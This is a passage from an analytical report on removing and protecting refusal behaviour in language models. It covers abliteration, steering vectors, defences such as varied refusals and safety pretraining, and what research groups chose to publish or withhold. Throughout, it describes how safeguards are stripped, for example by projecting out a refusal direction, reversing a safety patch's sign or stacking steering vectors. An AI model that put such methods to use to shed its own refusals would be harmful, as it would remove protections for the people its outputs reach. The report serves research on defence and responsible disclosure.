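His second test controlled for this by using the same 40 harmless chemistry questions throughout. He trained the model to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and stopped each run when the model refused about 60% of the questions. Again, more varied openings led to a higher stable rank and made refusal harder to remove. The edit had an advantage in both tests because Labunets computed the direction from the same prompts he tested it on.

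This defence is unusually easy for a developer to apply, since it only requires rewriting the refusals in the training data. It might even reduce over-refusal, because Kim and Kim's model answered more harmless requests after they cut the stock apology. But the evidence comes from one very small model, and Labunets didn't test edits that remove several directions at once, which a determined attacker would presumably try next. Varied training data also doesn't guarantee varied refusals, since the training replies in his first test had far more diverse openings than the refusals the model wrote. The change gives no obvious protection against fine-tuning either, and Labunets considers it unlikely to be a complete defence.

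### Safety from the start of training

Developers usually train a model to refuse after pre-training, when it has already learned from a large amount of unsafe text. Safety pretraining changes the pre-training text instead. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes refusal harder to remove by projection, known as abliteration.

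Agnihotri and colleagues used versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, that other researchers had trained with different combinations of four measures: keeping only text that a classifier rated as safe, rewriting unsafe text as educational or cautionary material, tagging harmful content, and adding dialogues containing refusals. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after deleting a refusal direction, and did the same with four ordinary open models.

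The version with all four ingredients held up best of the SmolLM2 variants, still refusing most harmful prompts after the edit. The version with only filtered and rewritten text refused harmful prompts most often before the edit but lost many of those refusals, so a high initial refusal rate didn't predict which model would withstand the edit. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of ingredients, which they say spreads safety across many features of the model so that no single direction controls it.

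This explanation is plausible, but the test may have been too easy. Qwen3, an ordinary chat model, also lost no refusals, although earlier work had found a previous Qwen generation very vulnerable. The way the researchers computed the direction could explain both results. According to the paper, before looking for the direction they subtracted the harmful average from the harmful activations and the harmless average from the harmless ones. This removes the difference between the two averages, which is what a steering vector captures. Some models may therefore have kept their refusals because the edit missed the right direction.

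Agnihotri and colleagues also didn't test whether the refusals survive fine-tuning. And safety pretraining is much more expensive than rewriting refusals, because a developer can't add it to a finished model.

### Missing knowledge and suppressed behaviour

A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the knowledge needed to explain it. Removing the refusal therefore takes little information, sometimes just one direction in the model's activations. If the model never learned the subject, removing the refusal won't produce an explanation until someone teaches it the subject.

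For example, one developer might train a model to avoid formal letters, while another removes every formal letter from the pre-training data. The first model still encodes the convention that a letter beginning "Dear Sir" ends "Yours faithfully", and a formality vector can bring it back. Steering can make the second model write more stiffly and avoid contractions, but it can't supply a convention that was missing from its training data.

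The Representation Noising experiments support this account of ordinary safety training. The researchers tested how accurately a simple classifier could detect harmful text from a model's activations. Harmful fine-tuning made the model much more harmful but the classifier no more accurate, so the training apparently used information the model already had rather than adding any. The robot experiments described earlier also support this account, because brief retraining restored a subtracted skill but taught nothing to a model that had never learned the skill.

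Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. They consider it more robust to filter dangerous subjects out of the pre-training data, but they still describe the technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

The 2026 tests of fine-tuning defences fit this ranking. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues included a model with heavily filtered pre-training data and measured how long it took to relearn biological knowledge relevant to weapons. It took longer than models with any of the earlier defences, but it did relearn the knowledge with enough training. Before any retraining, it scored 41% on the test, where guessing would score about 25%, so the filter did not remove everything. Filtering may not explain all of its advantage,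 because it was built on a different model from the others, and even the unfiltered version of that model learned only at relatively fast training speeds.

Filtering works best when the harm depends on specialised knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, it seems to be better at preventing complex behaviours, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. A model can presumably learn to be rude from ordinary language. Pre-training datasets are also so large that developers struggle to find every dangerous passage, and some of the knowledge they remove is valuable. For example, a model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities can't help anyone fix them. A filter also can't stop users from pasting the missing information into the prompt.

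As a method, filtering has as much control symmetry as steering, because a classifier that finds dangerous text for a developer to discard could also help someone collect it. But a person who downloads the filtered model gets neither the classifier nor the discarded text, so undoing the filtering takes much more work than reversing a steering vector.

### Steering within approved limits

The provider of a hosted model can create asymmetry without changing the model. For instance, it could offer a formality control that adds a fixed steering vector with a coefficient between −1 and 1. Users would choose the coefficient without seeing the vector, so they couldn't apply it at greater strength or project it out.

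A provider can make a control one-way by restricting its range. For example, it could let customers set the strictness of refusals anywhere from 0 to 1, where 0 is the normal model. A school could then make the model more cautious, but nobody could use the same control to make it less cautious than normal. The method itself would still work in both directions, because the provider could subtract the vector.

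A short list of directions and ranges would also give the provider a definite set to test, which matters because a direction's name is a poor guide to its effects. In Representation Engineering, the larger Llama 2 chat model complied with none of 500 harmful instructions without steering. It complied with all of them after the researchers added a vector for happiness, and with none after they added one for sadness. A provider that approved directions by name, without testing them, might well have offered users the happiness vector.

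Testing each control separately isn't enough, because their effects can add up. In the earlier example, adding the formality vector once moved the activation 1.5 units away from refusal. Suppose adding a humour vector once moves it another 1 unit, and the model stops refusing after a total of 2 units. Each control is safe on its own up to a coefficient of 1, but together they move the activation 2.5 units, and the model complies. With ten controls, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of extreme settings, and because the model's response can be nonlinear, some dangerous combinations may occur at intermediate settings. The provider could limit the total amount of steering, but this would make each control weaker.

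Controlling access also helps with fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and Atanasov point out that a provider that trains models on its customers' data can screen the data, check the model's answers and delete harmful models. The provider can also change the training itself. *Antibody* (2026) describes a defence that first strengthens the model's safety training and then reduces the influence of harmful examples during the customer's fine-tuning. Nobody can impose these measures on a person who trains an open-weight model on their own hardware.

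All of these protections disappear if someone steals the weights. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* mentions a possible remedy, which is to use cryptography so that only authorised people can modify the weights. Developers who release a model's weights openly can't restrict access to them. The forum post *Diffusion guided NLP better steering mostly a good thing* raises the possibility that better steering will widen the safety gap between open-weight models and hosted ones. Providers could use it to make their own models safer, while anyone with an open-weight model could use it to add or remove safety behaviour.

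## What have researchers published and what have they withheld?

Researchers who have found ways to strengthen or remove refusal have made opposite decisions about what to release. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues published their method for removing refusal together with the code. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, described the same kind of edit on a model with 320 billion parameters but kept their code private, although the edited model was already available to download. Two months later, Han and Takahashi announced that they plan to publish the code for their safety patch but restrict the patch itself.

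### What there is to release

A contrastive study can produce six kinds of material: a paper, code, a contrast set, a vector or weight difference, an edited model, and the model's answers during testing. Researchers can publish or withhold each separately, but withholding one achieves little if readers can recreate it from the others.

Suppose a researcher publishes a few hundred pairs of formal and informal replies but keeps the formality vector private. Anyone with the same open-weight model can compute the same vector from the pairs. If the researcher withholds the pairs as well, readers can write their own. The resulting vector won't be identical, but it will probably work to some degree. Bodin and colleagues built seven refusal vectors from different collections, and all of them worked to some degree.

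Anyone who has both the original and the edited model can also work out which direction the researcher deleted, even if the researcher never published it. In the earlier example of projection, a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) became one with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). Subtracting the new matrix from the old one leaves the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), so the edit changed only the first coordinate of the layer's output, which means the deleted direction was (1, 0). In a real model, rounding would make the answer approximate.

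Withholding items can therefore protect less than it seems to. Shi and colleagues withhold their refusal direction, but the original and edited weights are both public, so the direction can probably be recovered in the same way. Someone who did this would gain little, since they would already have the edited model.

| Item | Arditi and colleagues, June 2024 | Shi and colleagues, September 2026 | Bodin and colleagues, October 2026 | Han and Takahashi, November 2026 |
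|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Published | Published, with some engineering detail | Published | Published |
| Code | Released | Withheld | Not covered by the ethics statement | To be released if a conference accepts the paper |
| Contrast set | Drawn from public collections | Selection of prompts withheld | Drawn from public collections | Drawn from public benchmarks; exact division to be released |
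| Vector or weight difference | Computable with the released code | Withheld | Not covered by the ethics statement | To be released with a misuse review |
| Edited model | Can be made with the released code | Already public | None needed, because the steering acts during a run | None needed, because users attach the patch themselves |
| Harmful outputs | Samples printed | Not covered by the release statement | Withheld, except for some first sentences | Dangerous details omitted where needed |

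*Release decisions as the researchers describe them.*

### The code or the vector

Arditi and colleagues first described their method in April 2024 in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which linked to a demonstration that anyone could run. The paper followed in June, with a link to the code on its first page. By then, the main things needed to remove refusal from an open-weight chat model were public, including the harmful prompts the method uses, which came from existing collections.

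Han and Takahashi are more cautious, although their tool is meant to make models safer. They call their direction vectors "controlled artifacts" and warn that someone could weaken refusal by applying a leaked patch with its sign reversed, or could stack several patches without authorisation. They propose staged disclosure, which means releasing parts of a work at different times or to different people, after a review for misuse. If a conference accepts their paper, they plan to publish the code that makes the patch, the test system and the exact division of the benchmark questions. They consider the patches and the details of which layers they act on security-sensitive, and plan to release them only with a misuse review and a statement of what they are not for.

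The release was planned but had not happened when the paper came out in November 2026. The release policy doesn't specify a reviewer, criteria for passing the review, or a timetable. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether the review would stop anyone.

A bigger weakness is that readers could rebuild the restricted part of the package from the public parts. The directions come from public benchmarks and official chat models that anyone can download, so a reader with the code and the exact split of the questions could recompute them. The restriction would then mainly affect people who could attach a patch and reverse its sign but couldn't run published code. There are probably few such people, and most would find it easier to download a model whose safety behaviour somebody else has already removed.

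Shi and colleagues argue that their code is more dangerous than the public edited weights, because the weights are one particular model, while the code would work on other models of the same broad design. They therefore withhold the code, the fitted refusal direction, the additional directions computed for the subjects on which refusal was hardest to remove, and the prompts used to compute those directions. They do name the subjects, which they think helps defenders without helping an attacker remove the remaining refusals.

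Their distinction between a tool and a single product of the tool is sound, because a vector from one model is of little use on an unrelated one, while the code can compute a new vector for each model. The distinction is less sharp for Han and Takahashi's patch, which they designed to work on every model fine-tuned from the same base. If the reversed patch transfers as well as the original, one leaked file could weaken refusal in all of those models. This is as good a reason to be careful with the code as it is to treat their vectors more carefully than most.

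Restricting the patch also makes it less useful to the people it is supposed to help. Han and Takahashi present low cost as its main advantage. Once a patch exists for a family of models, an organisation can attach it without computing a direction or retraining anything. An organisation that first has to pass a review, or compute the patch from the published code, loses some of that advantage.

### An edited model that was already public

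An edited model is the easiest of the six items to misuse because it needs no further work. Shi and colleagues write that the edited weights and a description of them were already public, under the same licence as the original model, and that their paper doesn't change this. None of the other three groups in the table announced releasing an edited model.

That description leaves out who published the weights. The paper's footnote links to an account with the same name as the paper's research programme, so the researchers' own organisation seems to have released the model. If it did, the weights were "already public" because of the organisation's own earlier decision, and the researchers can't treat that as an outside circumstance that made their choices less important. The paper's ethics section doesn't discuss whether releasing the weights was right.

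Elsewhere in the paper, Shi and colleagues make a case for the release. They point out that security researchers need models that will analyse malware, phishing and the logic of attacks, and that a model can't do this work if it refuses requests because of how they look. Hugging Face's staff had the same problem when a commercial model refused to examine records of an attack. This supports giving security researchers access to such a model, but it doesn't show why everyone else should have it too. The researchers don't compare an open download with a release to security staff with verified identities.

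### Harmful outputs

To show that an edit worked, researchers have to show that the model now answers requests it used to refuse. In the main text of their paper, Arditi and colleagues print the opening of a defamatory article about an invented US president and refer readers to an appendix for more examples. In their forum post, they use more dangerous requests, printing the beginnings of an answer about explosives and of a phishing email, which they describe as cherry-picked.

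By 2026, researchers were publishing less of their models' harmful output. Bodin and colleagues don't release any responses to harmful prompts, and their appendix shows only the first sentence when it illustrates compliance with a harmful request. Han and Takahashi leave out usable harmful details where they think it necessary. Four or five papers are too few to establish a trend, but withholding outputs is the only restriction these groups adopted that didn't also require them to explain how others would reproduce the method.

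Restricting the release of harmful outputs has two possible benefits. It keeps the content from spreading, which matters little for a vague answer from a small model and more for an accurate answer from a capable one. It also withholds potential training data. Arditi and colleagues note that removing refusal by fine-tuning requires examples of harmful requests with answers, while their own method needs only the requests. A full archive of successful outputs could therefore help someone use the older fine-tuning method, although such collections already exist.

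Publishing only the first sentences of answers also makes the results harder to check, which none of the ethics statements mention. The attack success rate depends on the judge, and judges often disagree about which answers are harmful. Bodin and colleagues used a single judge model and acknowledge that their error estimates leave out its mistakes. Readers could have another judge score the full answers, but first sentences aren't enough for this because an answer may begin by agreeing and then say nothing useful. Readers can still produce new answers from the public models, but that repeats the experiment instead of checking it.

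A compromise would be to share the answers with other researchers on request. None of the four release statements includes this option, although it would fit easily into staged disclosure.

### Warnings without restrictions

Other researchers acknowledge that their methods are reversible and release them anyway. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) builds steering vectors from features that a separate algorithm finds in a model's activations. Most of the work concerns the type of question a model asks in a discussion, such as one about causes or alternatives. A smaller experiment steers a model away from harmful answers and towards harmless ones, using a score equal to the distance from the harmful answers minus the distance from the harmless ones. Swapping the two sets of answers reverses the score's sign, so the same procedure would then search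 for a vector that makes the model less safe.

Morise states that someone could apply a safety direction with the opposite sign to increase unsafe behaviour. Its ethics statement sets no limit on release, but recommends standard precautions in practical systems, such as a filter that checks the model's answers before users see them. This is good advice for a company that runs a model for other people, but it doesn't address the risk of reversal, because a person who reverses the direction on their own computer can leave the filter out.

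Li and colleagues, who found that steering towards unrelated traits can weaken refusal, also concede that people could misuse their findings. They promise to release their code, and argue that researchers need to understand the dangers of steering to reduce them. They add that they foresee no direct negative use of their evaluation framework, which seems too optimistic. Although the framework isn't dangerous in itself, it measures how much each vector weakens refusal, with and without a jailbreak. That could help an attacker choose the most effective combination as easily as it could help a developer avoid it.

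Any restriction on ordinary steering vectors would come late, as the traits in that study show. Li and colleagues modelled their vectors on behaviour vectors that earlier researchers had made public, including ones for sycophancy and hallucination. Nobody chose those traits for their effect on refusal, which became clear only after the vectors had been released. A misuse reviewer who looked only at a vector's label would presumably have approved them.

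Access controls and logs would be stronger measures than a warning, but they work only if the provider keeps the vector on its own computers. The provider can then decide who may use the vector, limit the coefficient and record each use. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded the vector, or the code and the model needed to compute it. Liang and colleagues recommended usage guidelines and safety validation for any release of their helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. These would at least tell honest users what the vectors do, though people who intend to misuse them can ignore the guidelines.

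### The conference checklist

Conferences have some influence over these decisions because researchers want their papers accepted. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference where Arditi and colleagues presented their work in 2024, requires authors to complete a checklist. They answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification, which reviewers can read.

In one answer, authors have to state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet. Suitable safeguards include usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. According to the instructions, effective safeguards are difficult to provide and many papers don't need them, but authors should make a good-faith effort.

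Researchers who publish steering papers can often answer "not applicable" because the question is worded in terms of data and models. Suppose a researcher publishes a paper and code for making a chat model less formal. The model belongs to somebody else, the example replies come from a public collection, and the researcher hasn't uploaded the edited version. On a literal reading, the researcher has released neither a model nor a dataset. The answer would be the same if the code removed refusal instead, even if running it produced a model without that safeguard within an hour.

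The instructions can also be read more strictly, so that "not applicable" means the paper poses no such risk. An author whose ethics statement explains that a vector can weaken refusal would find it hard to claim that. The two readings give different answers for the same paper, but the literal one fits the examples better, since they include neither code nor vectors.

The checklist also encourages release, because authors must say whether they provide open access to the data and code needed to reproduce their main results. They may answer "no" and give a reason, so the checklist doesn't force anyone to release a dangerous tool. But the code question applies to almost every experimental paper, whereas authors can often treat the safeguards question as not applicable. A researcher with no strong view about misuse will find it easier to release the code than to explain why they didn't.

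Adding code, vectors and weight differences to the examples would remove the ambiguity with little effort. Authors could still publish, but they would have to write down why they thought it was safe, which would give reviewers something specific to question. Reviewers cannot check what authors do after acceptance, so they would still have to trust authors to keep a promise of staged disclosure.

### "It was already known"

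Most groups that publish say the danger existed before their paper. Arditi and colleagues relied on earlier work showing that fine-tuning can remove refusal. Bodin and colleagues describe their directions as simple differences of means that are "already known to work". Shi and colleagues write that the method was published in 2024 with an implementation, which Arditi and colleagues released.

All of these statements are true, and earlier experiments support them. Removal was already possible, but the new work may still have made it easier. Arditi and colleagues estimate that their method can remove safety behaviour from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $5 of computing, and add that it needs neither the usual training procedure nor a set of harmful answers. Shi and colleagues quote a cost of under $200 for an earlier fine-tuning attack on a model of that size. The difference would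 deter few serious attackers, so the saving in skill and preparation is probably more important than the saving in money.

The argument also gets easier to make each time someone uses it. Suppose making a formal model informal takes 40 hours. One paper cuts this to 20 hours, a second to 10 and a third to 5. Each team can correctly say that informal models already existed and that it only halved the work, but together they have cut it by a factor of eight. The release by Arditi and colleagues was a new step that needed a justification in 2024, and by 2026 it had become part of the justification for the next step.

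In the forum post, Arditi and colleagues also argued that the base versions of the tested models were public. Base models have little trained refusal to remove, but they are much less convenient than chat models, which follow instructions. Removing refusal from a chat model gives a person a model that follows instructions and lacks that safeguard. The public base models are therefore evidence that the underlying knowledge was already available, but weaker evidence of how much convenience the new method added. Arditi and colleagues didn't repeat the argument in their paper's ethics statement.

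### "It adds little risk"

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. In their forum post, Arditi and colleagues wrote that they didn't think disclosure introduced any new risk. In their paper two months later, they weakened this claim slightly, acknowledging that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but they believed that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models.

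Neither version came with a measurement, which would have been hard to provide before anyone had used the method. The free program behind more than half of the new stripped models in early 2026 uses the same technique. The 10a Labs census doesn't show how much of this depended on the original code, since others could have written their own from the paper, or how many of those models people would have made by fine-tuning instead. But many people did use the technique, so "marginally" seems to understate its effect on the supply of stripped models, though no one has measured its effect on harm.

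Arditi now sounds less certain. He told Stokel-Walker in an interview that he felt torn about models stripped of safety behaviour, but he didn't offer a revised assessment or say that the group should have withheld the work.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that misuse of the models of the time might pose a relatively low risk. They cited work by Mouton and colleagues and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which is a company policy and not a risk assessment. They also warned that the risk could grow as models improved. The risk has changed at least for hacking, where the best open-weight models now rival hosted models that were among the strongest available earlier in 2026. A researcher who releases a similar method today can't rely on the 2024 conclusion, because the method would apply to much more capable models.

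Shi and colleagues are unusually open about how their paper could help attackers. They admit that it isn't "cost-neutral for an attacker", because it includes engineering details that make the edit less uncertain, although they say it doesn't reduce the computing or data required. They argue that defenders gain more than attackers do. They explain this view better than most researchers do, but it remains an opinion because they don't estimate how much either side gains.

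### "It needs access to the model"

Bodin and colleagues point out that activation steering requires access to a model's internals. This requirement offers no protection for open-weight models, including both models in their experiment, because anyone can access their internals.

The argument would be stronger for a particular vector, since each one fits few models and releasing it may do limited damage. For the method in general, the need for access only determines who is exposed. They include the users of nearly every model these researchers study, because the researchers need the same access to do their work.

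The same ethics statement contains a better-supported claim about a different risk. Part of the study scored texts by how likely the model was to have trained on them, and someone could misuse such scores to discover private training data. Bodin and colleagues tested this by comparing training examples with other texts from the same source. The scores separated the two groups at 0.516 to 0.540, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so for this model and these scores the method barely worked as an attack on privacy. They had to rely on other arguments about steering, because their own results show that the reversed vector works very well.

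### "It helps defenders"

When Arditi and colleagues published, their argument that the work would help defenders was mostly a hope. They wanted to show how fragile safety training was, encourage better methods and inform decisions about releasing more powerful models.

Defenders have since used the refusal direction in their own work, which gives some support to the hope for better methods. Han and Takahashi describe earlier work on refusal directions as the technical basis for their patch, which raised the average safety score in all four groups of models they tested. Li and colleagues used the direction to explain why unrelated vectors weaken safety. Other researchers have used it to strengthen refusal permanently or to test new kinds of safety training.

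It is harder to show that defenders gained more than attackers did. Han and Takahashi note that a successful defence is harder to demonstrate than a successful attack. An attacker can stop once the model complies, while a defender also has to check that the model still answers harmless requests and hasn't lost other abilities. Their own patch made most of the groups it protected somewhat worse at answering harmless requests, at other tasks, or at both. The defensive results also come from experiments, whereas people have already published and downloaded thousands of stripped models. There is no comparable count of models that organisations have protected with a refusal direction.

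The hope of influencing release decisions has less support. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 more than two years after the paper, with strong hacking abilities and safeguards that simple techniques often defeated. This is only one company, and others may have delayed or cancelled releases without saying so, but none of the ethics statements names a developer that changed its plans because of this research.

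Shi and colleagues give a more concrete example of defensive value. They found that a common shortcut for locating the relevant weights can miss most of them without reporting an error. A safety audit that used the same shortcut would also appear to succeed while overlooking most of the model. The benefit is plausible because the fault is specific and a defender could correct it. But they didn't run such an audit, and an attacker could use the same detail to correct the fault.

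### What withholding costs other researchers

The main scientific reason to release code is to let others replicate the result. Shi and colleagues withheld theirs, and they acknowledge that anyone who wants to verify their result has to rebuild the software from the written description. They don't estimate how much engineering effort that would take.

The researchers also say that their paper contains everything needed for an independent implementation. This is meant to reassure other researchers, but attackers with the same skills can use the paper too. Restricting the software delays both groups by the time a competent engineer needs to write it.

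For the model in the study, withholding the code mostly hinders scientists. Anyone who wants the model without its refusals can download the edited version. A scientist can also download it and confirm that it refuses less, but has to rebuild the software to find out whether the method works as described. Withholding the code is more useful for other models, where no edited version exists yet and an attacker would also have to rebuild the software.

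## Does withholding a method or a vector reduce harm?

Withholding a result reduces harm only if it keeps the result from someone who would misuse it and couldn't easily get it another way. It may also keep the result from people who could use it to protect others from misuse. AI researchers have argued about this tradeoff since at least 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back its largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

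### Attackers, defenders and patches

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their arguments from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program there usually warns its maker before telling the public. OpenAI compared its staged release to this practice. Researchers who published similar models replied that malicious people would build their own anyway, and that secrecy is a poor defence. These are also standard arguments in computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that they carry over to AI.

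Whether withholding a method or a vector reduces harm depends first on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. With a paper on formality vectors, for example, a specialist could have worked out the method alone and someone who has never run a model can't use it, so the main beneficiary is a programmer who can follow the method but wouldn't have invented it. What researchers release also matters. An insight mostly helps people who are nearly experts, code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training.

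To benefit from published knowledge, defenders must be able to use it, and they need a fix that works and a way to spread it. A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are also hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress.

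Like a flaw in a physical lock, the removal of refusal from an open-weight model seems harder to fix than a software flaw. The developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, and no one has yet shown that a training method can protect the next model against both steering and fine-tuning. Publishing a paper can still warn defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this helps only if defenders don't already know about the problem. By 2026, most developers of open-weight models presumably know that people can remove refusal, so if attackers learn little from another paper on the subject, defenders may learn little from it too.

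### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. A researcher names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences against it. The researcher then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

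They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make such images with editing software, but once someone has tuned an open model to a particular person, users with no special skill can produce them, sometimes on a phone.

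The first judgement is out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models in this way, and they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open-weight models can now build complete attacks without human help. The second case is more relevant to steering, because open models mainly reduced the skill needed to make the images. Experts could already make them, just as experts can already remove refusal from a model.

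Whether withholding a method or vector reduces harm can depend on the baseline chosen. In their January 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues warn that small added risks can build up, which they call a "boiling frog" problem. They say that companies or regulators must first set the level of risk they will tolerate. Shevlane and Dafoe go further and reject the common excuses that another group would soon publish the same thing and that most of it is already in the literature. They want each researcher to ask what decision he or she would like the whole field to make.

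For steering, the two approaches can give opposite answers. One more refusal vector adds almost nothing to what is already public, but that doesn't mean everyone who makes such vectors, or the programs that compute them, should publish them. Whether everyone should publish is a useful question for a conference or a funder, whose rules apply to many researchers at once. It is less useful for a single team when many of the people releasing models stripped of safety behaviour are outside the research community and wouldn't follow its rules.

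Kapoor and colleagues say that their marginal risk framework is not a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the risk or account for unforeseen threats.

### The debate over publishing interpretability research

Steering is closely related to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a network produce its behaviour. In 2023, researchers in that field debated whether to publish their findings, but their main worry was that publishing would advance AI's capabilities faster than its safety.

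In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) wrote that they knew of two papers on improving models that had an interpretability finding as a main motivation, but of no case in which making a network easier to understand had also made it more capable. They suspected this was because the field was still too immature to be useful for either purpose. They recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely. They also warned that five harmless publications are little evidence that a major one will be harmless, because a few findings have most of the impact.

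In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) argued that researchers should stop publishing once their work could significantly advance AI capabilities. He suggested sharing it within a network of people from different organisations who had committed not to use it to advance capabilities, and accepted that this would slow research down. One commenter replied that Soares underestimated the downside because he treated interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it is instead a set of tools, the commenter argued, those tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them.

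Nobody seems to have known how such a network would work in practice. In the comments under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, someone asked how researchers could keep work within a trusted group that extended beyond one organisation, and whether anyone had tried it. The person who had proposed this replied that he mostly meant a single research group, because he had no better idea.

Two of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish. Stephen Casper said that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Neel Nanda thought the same of most research that could directly cause harm if published, but he opposed secrecy in general and wanted a large, open field. A year later he co-published the refusal direction, so he evidently didn't consider it research of that kind.

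In a recent survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to weigh the harm that detailed accounts of safety mechanisms could do, to leave some unpublished, and to help developers fix a weakness before describing it in public. But they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research, because openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. These positions are compatible if researchers withhold particular details rather than whole subjects. Fixing a weakness before publishing it is much more useful for hosted models than for weights that people have already downloaded.

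The argument that code should be released because others will verify the result depends on how likely they are to do so. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot in which one person coded the papers, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication that comes after it.

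### A model of who gets delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for Shevlane and Dafoe's first concern, whether people would get the knowledge anyway. The paper is about releasing a model's weights, but its reasoning applies more generally. If a laboratory withholds a model, other groups look for a substitute. They may build one, steal one, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor's release.

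Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. Its average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Let q be how much capability the model would give the group. Release provides all of q immediately, but a group that would have found a substitute by time t is no better off at that date than it would have been without the release. The expected gain from release is therefore

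gain at time t = q × (chance of having no substitute) = qe^(−λt)

Suppose a company withholds a tool for making models write formally, and its rivals need two years on average to find an equivalent. Then λ is 0.5 per year, and the rivals have a 61% chance of still lacking such a tool after one year. Releasing the tool would therefore raise their expected capability at that point by 0.61q.

Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute even under restrictions. Defenders include the many people and organisations that maintain and protect software. Opportunists are attackers with few resources who mainly use whatever is easy to get.

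| Group | Rate λ | Average wait | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q | 0.06q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q | 0.12q |
| Opportunists | near 0 | very long | nearly q | nearly q |

*Gains calculated from Commey's baseline rates, with the same q for every group.*

At these rates, release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because the adversaries are more likely to have found a substitute without it. Withholding the model would therefore delay defenders more than the adversaries it was mainly meant to stop. By the third year, release makes little difference to either group, but opportunists would still gain almost the full benefit from it.

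The rates are illustrative assumptions, and the result depends on them. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82q for adversaries and only 0.22q for defenders after a year. Commey warns against estimating the rates from the lag between open and closed models, because the gap between two release dates doesn't measure how long a particular group needs to obtain a model and put it to use.

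The capability may also be more useful to one side. In Commey's own baseline, q is 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With these values, adversaries gain 0.43 after a year and defenders gain 0.47, so more than half of the defenders' advantage disappears.

### Why a larger gain for defenders isn't enough

Deciding whether to release something requires knowing both who gains more capability and what they do with it. Commey weighs the protective value of the defenders' gain against the harm from both groups of attackers plus a penalty for being unable to recall the release.

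This comparison is sensitive to how much harm opportunists cause, as some invented weights show. Suppose each unit of capability prevents one unit of harm when a defender has it and causes one unit when a sophisticated adversary has it. If opportunists cause as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries, release prevents 0.50 units of harm after a year and adds 0.39 + 1.00 = 1.39. But opportunists are probably less effective. If they cause a tenth as much harm, release adds 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49, which almost exactly cancels the benefit. If they cause a twentieth as much, it adds 0.44, so release prevents slightly more harm than it causes, as long as the added harm from being unable to reverse it is small.

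In this example, the decision depends on how much harm opportunists would do. Commey lists this as one of six inputs to the model that nobody has yet estimated. The others include how long adversaries need to find a substitute and how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work.

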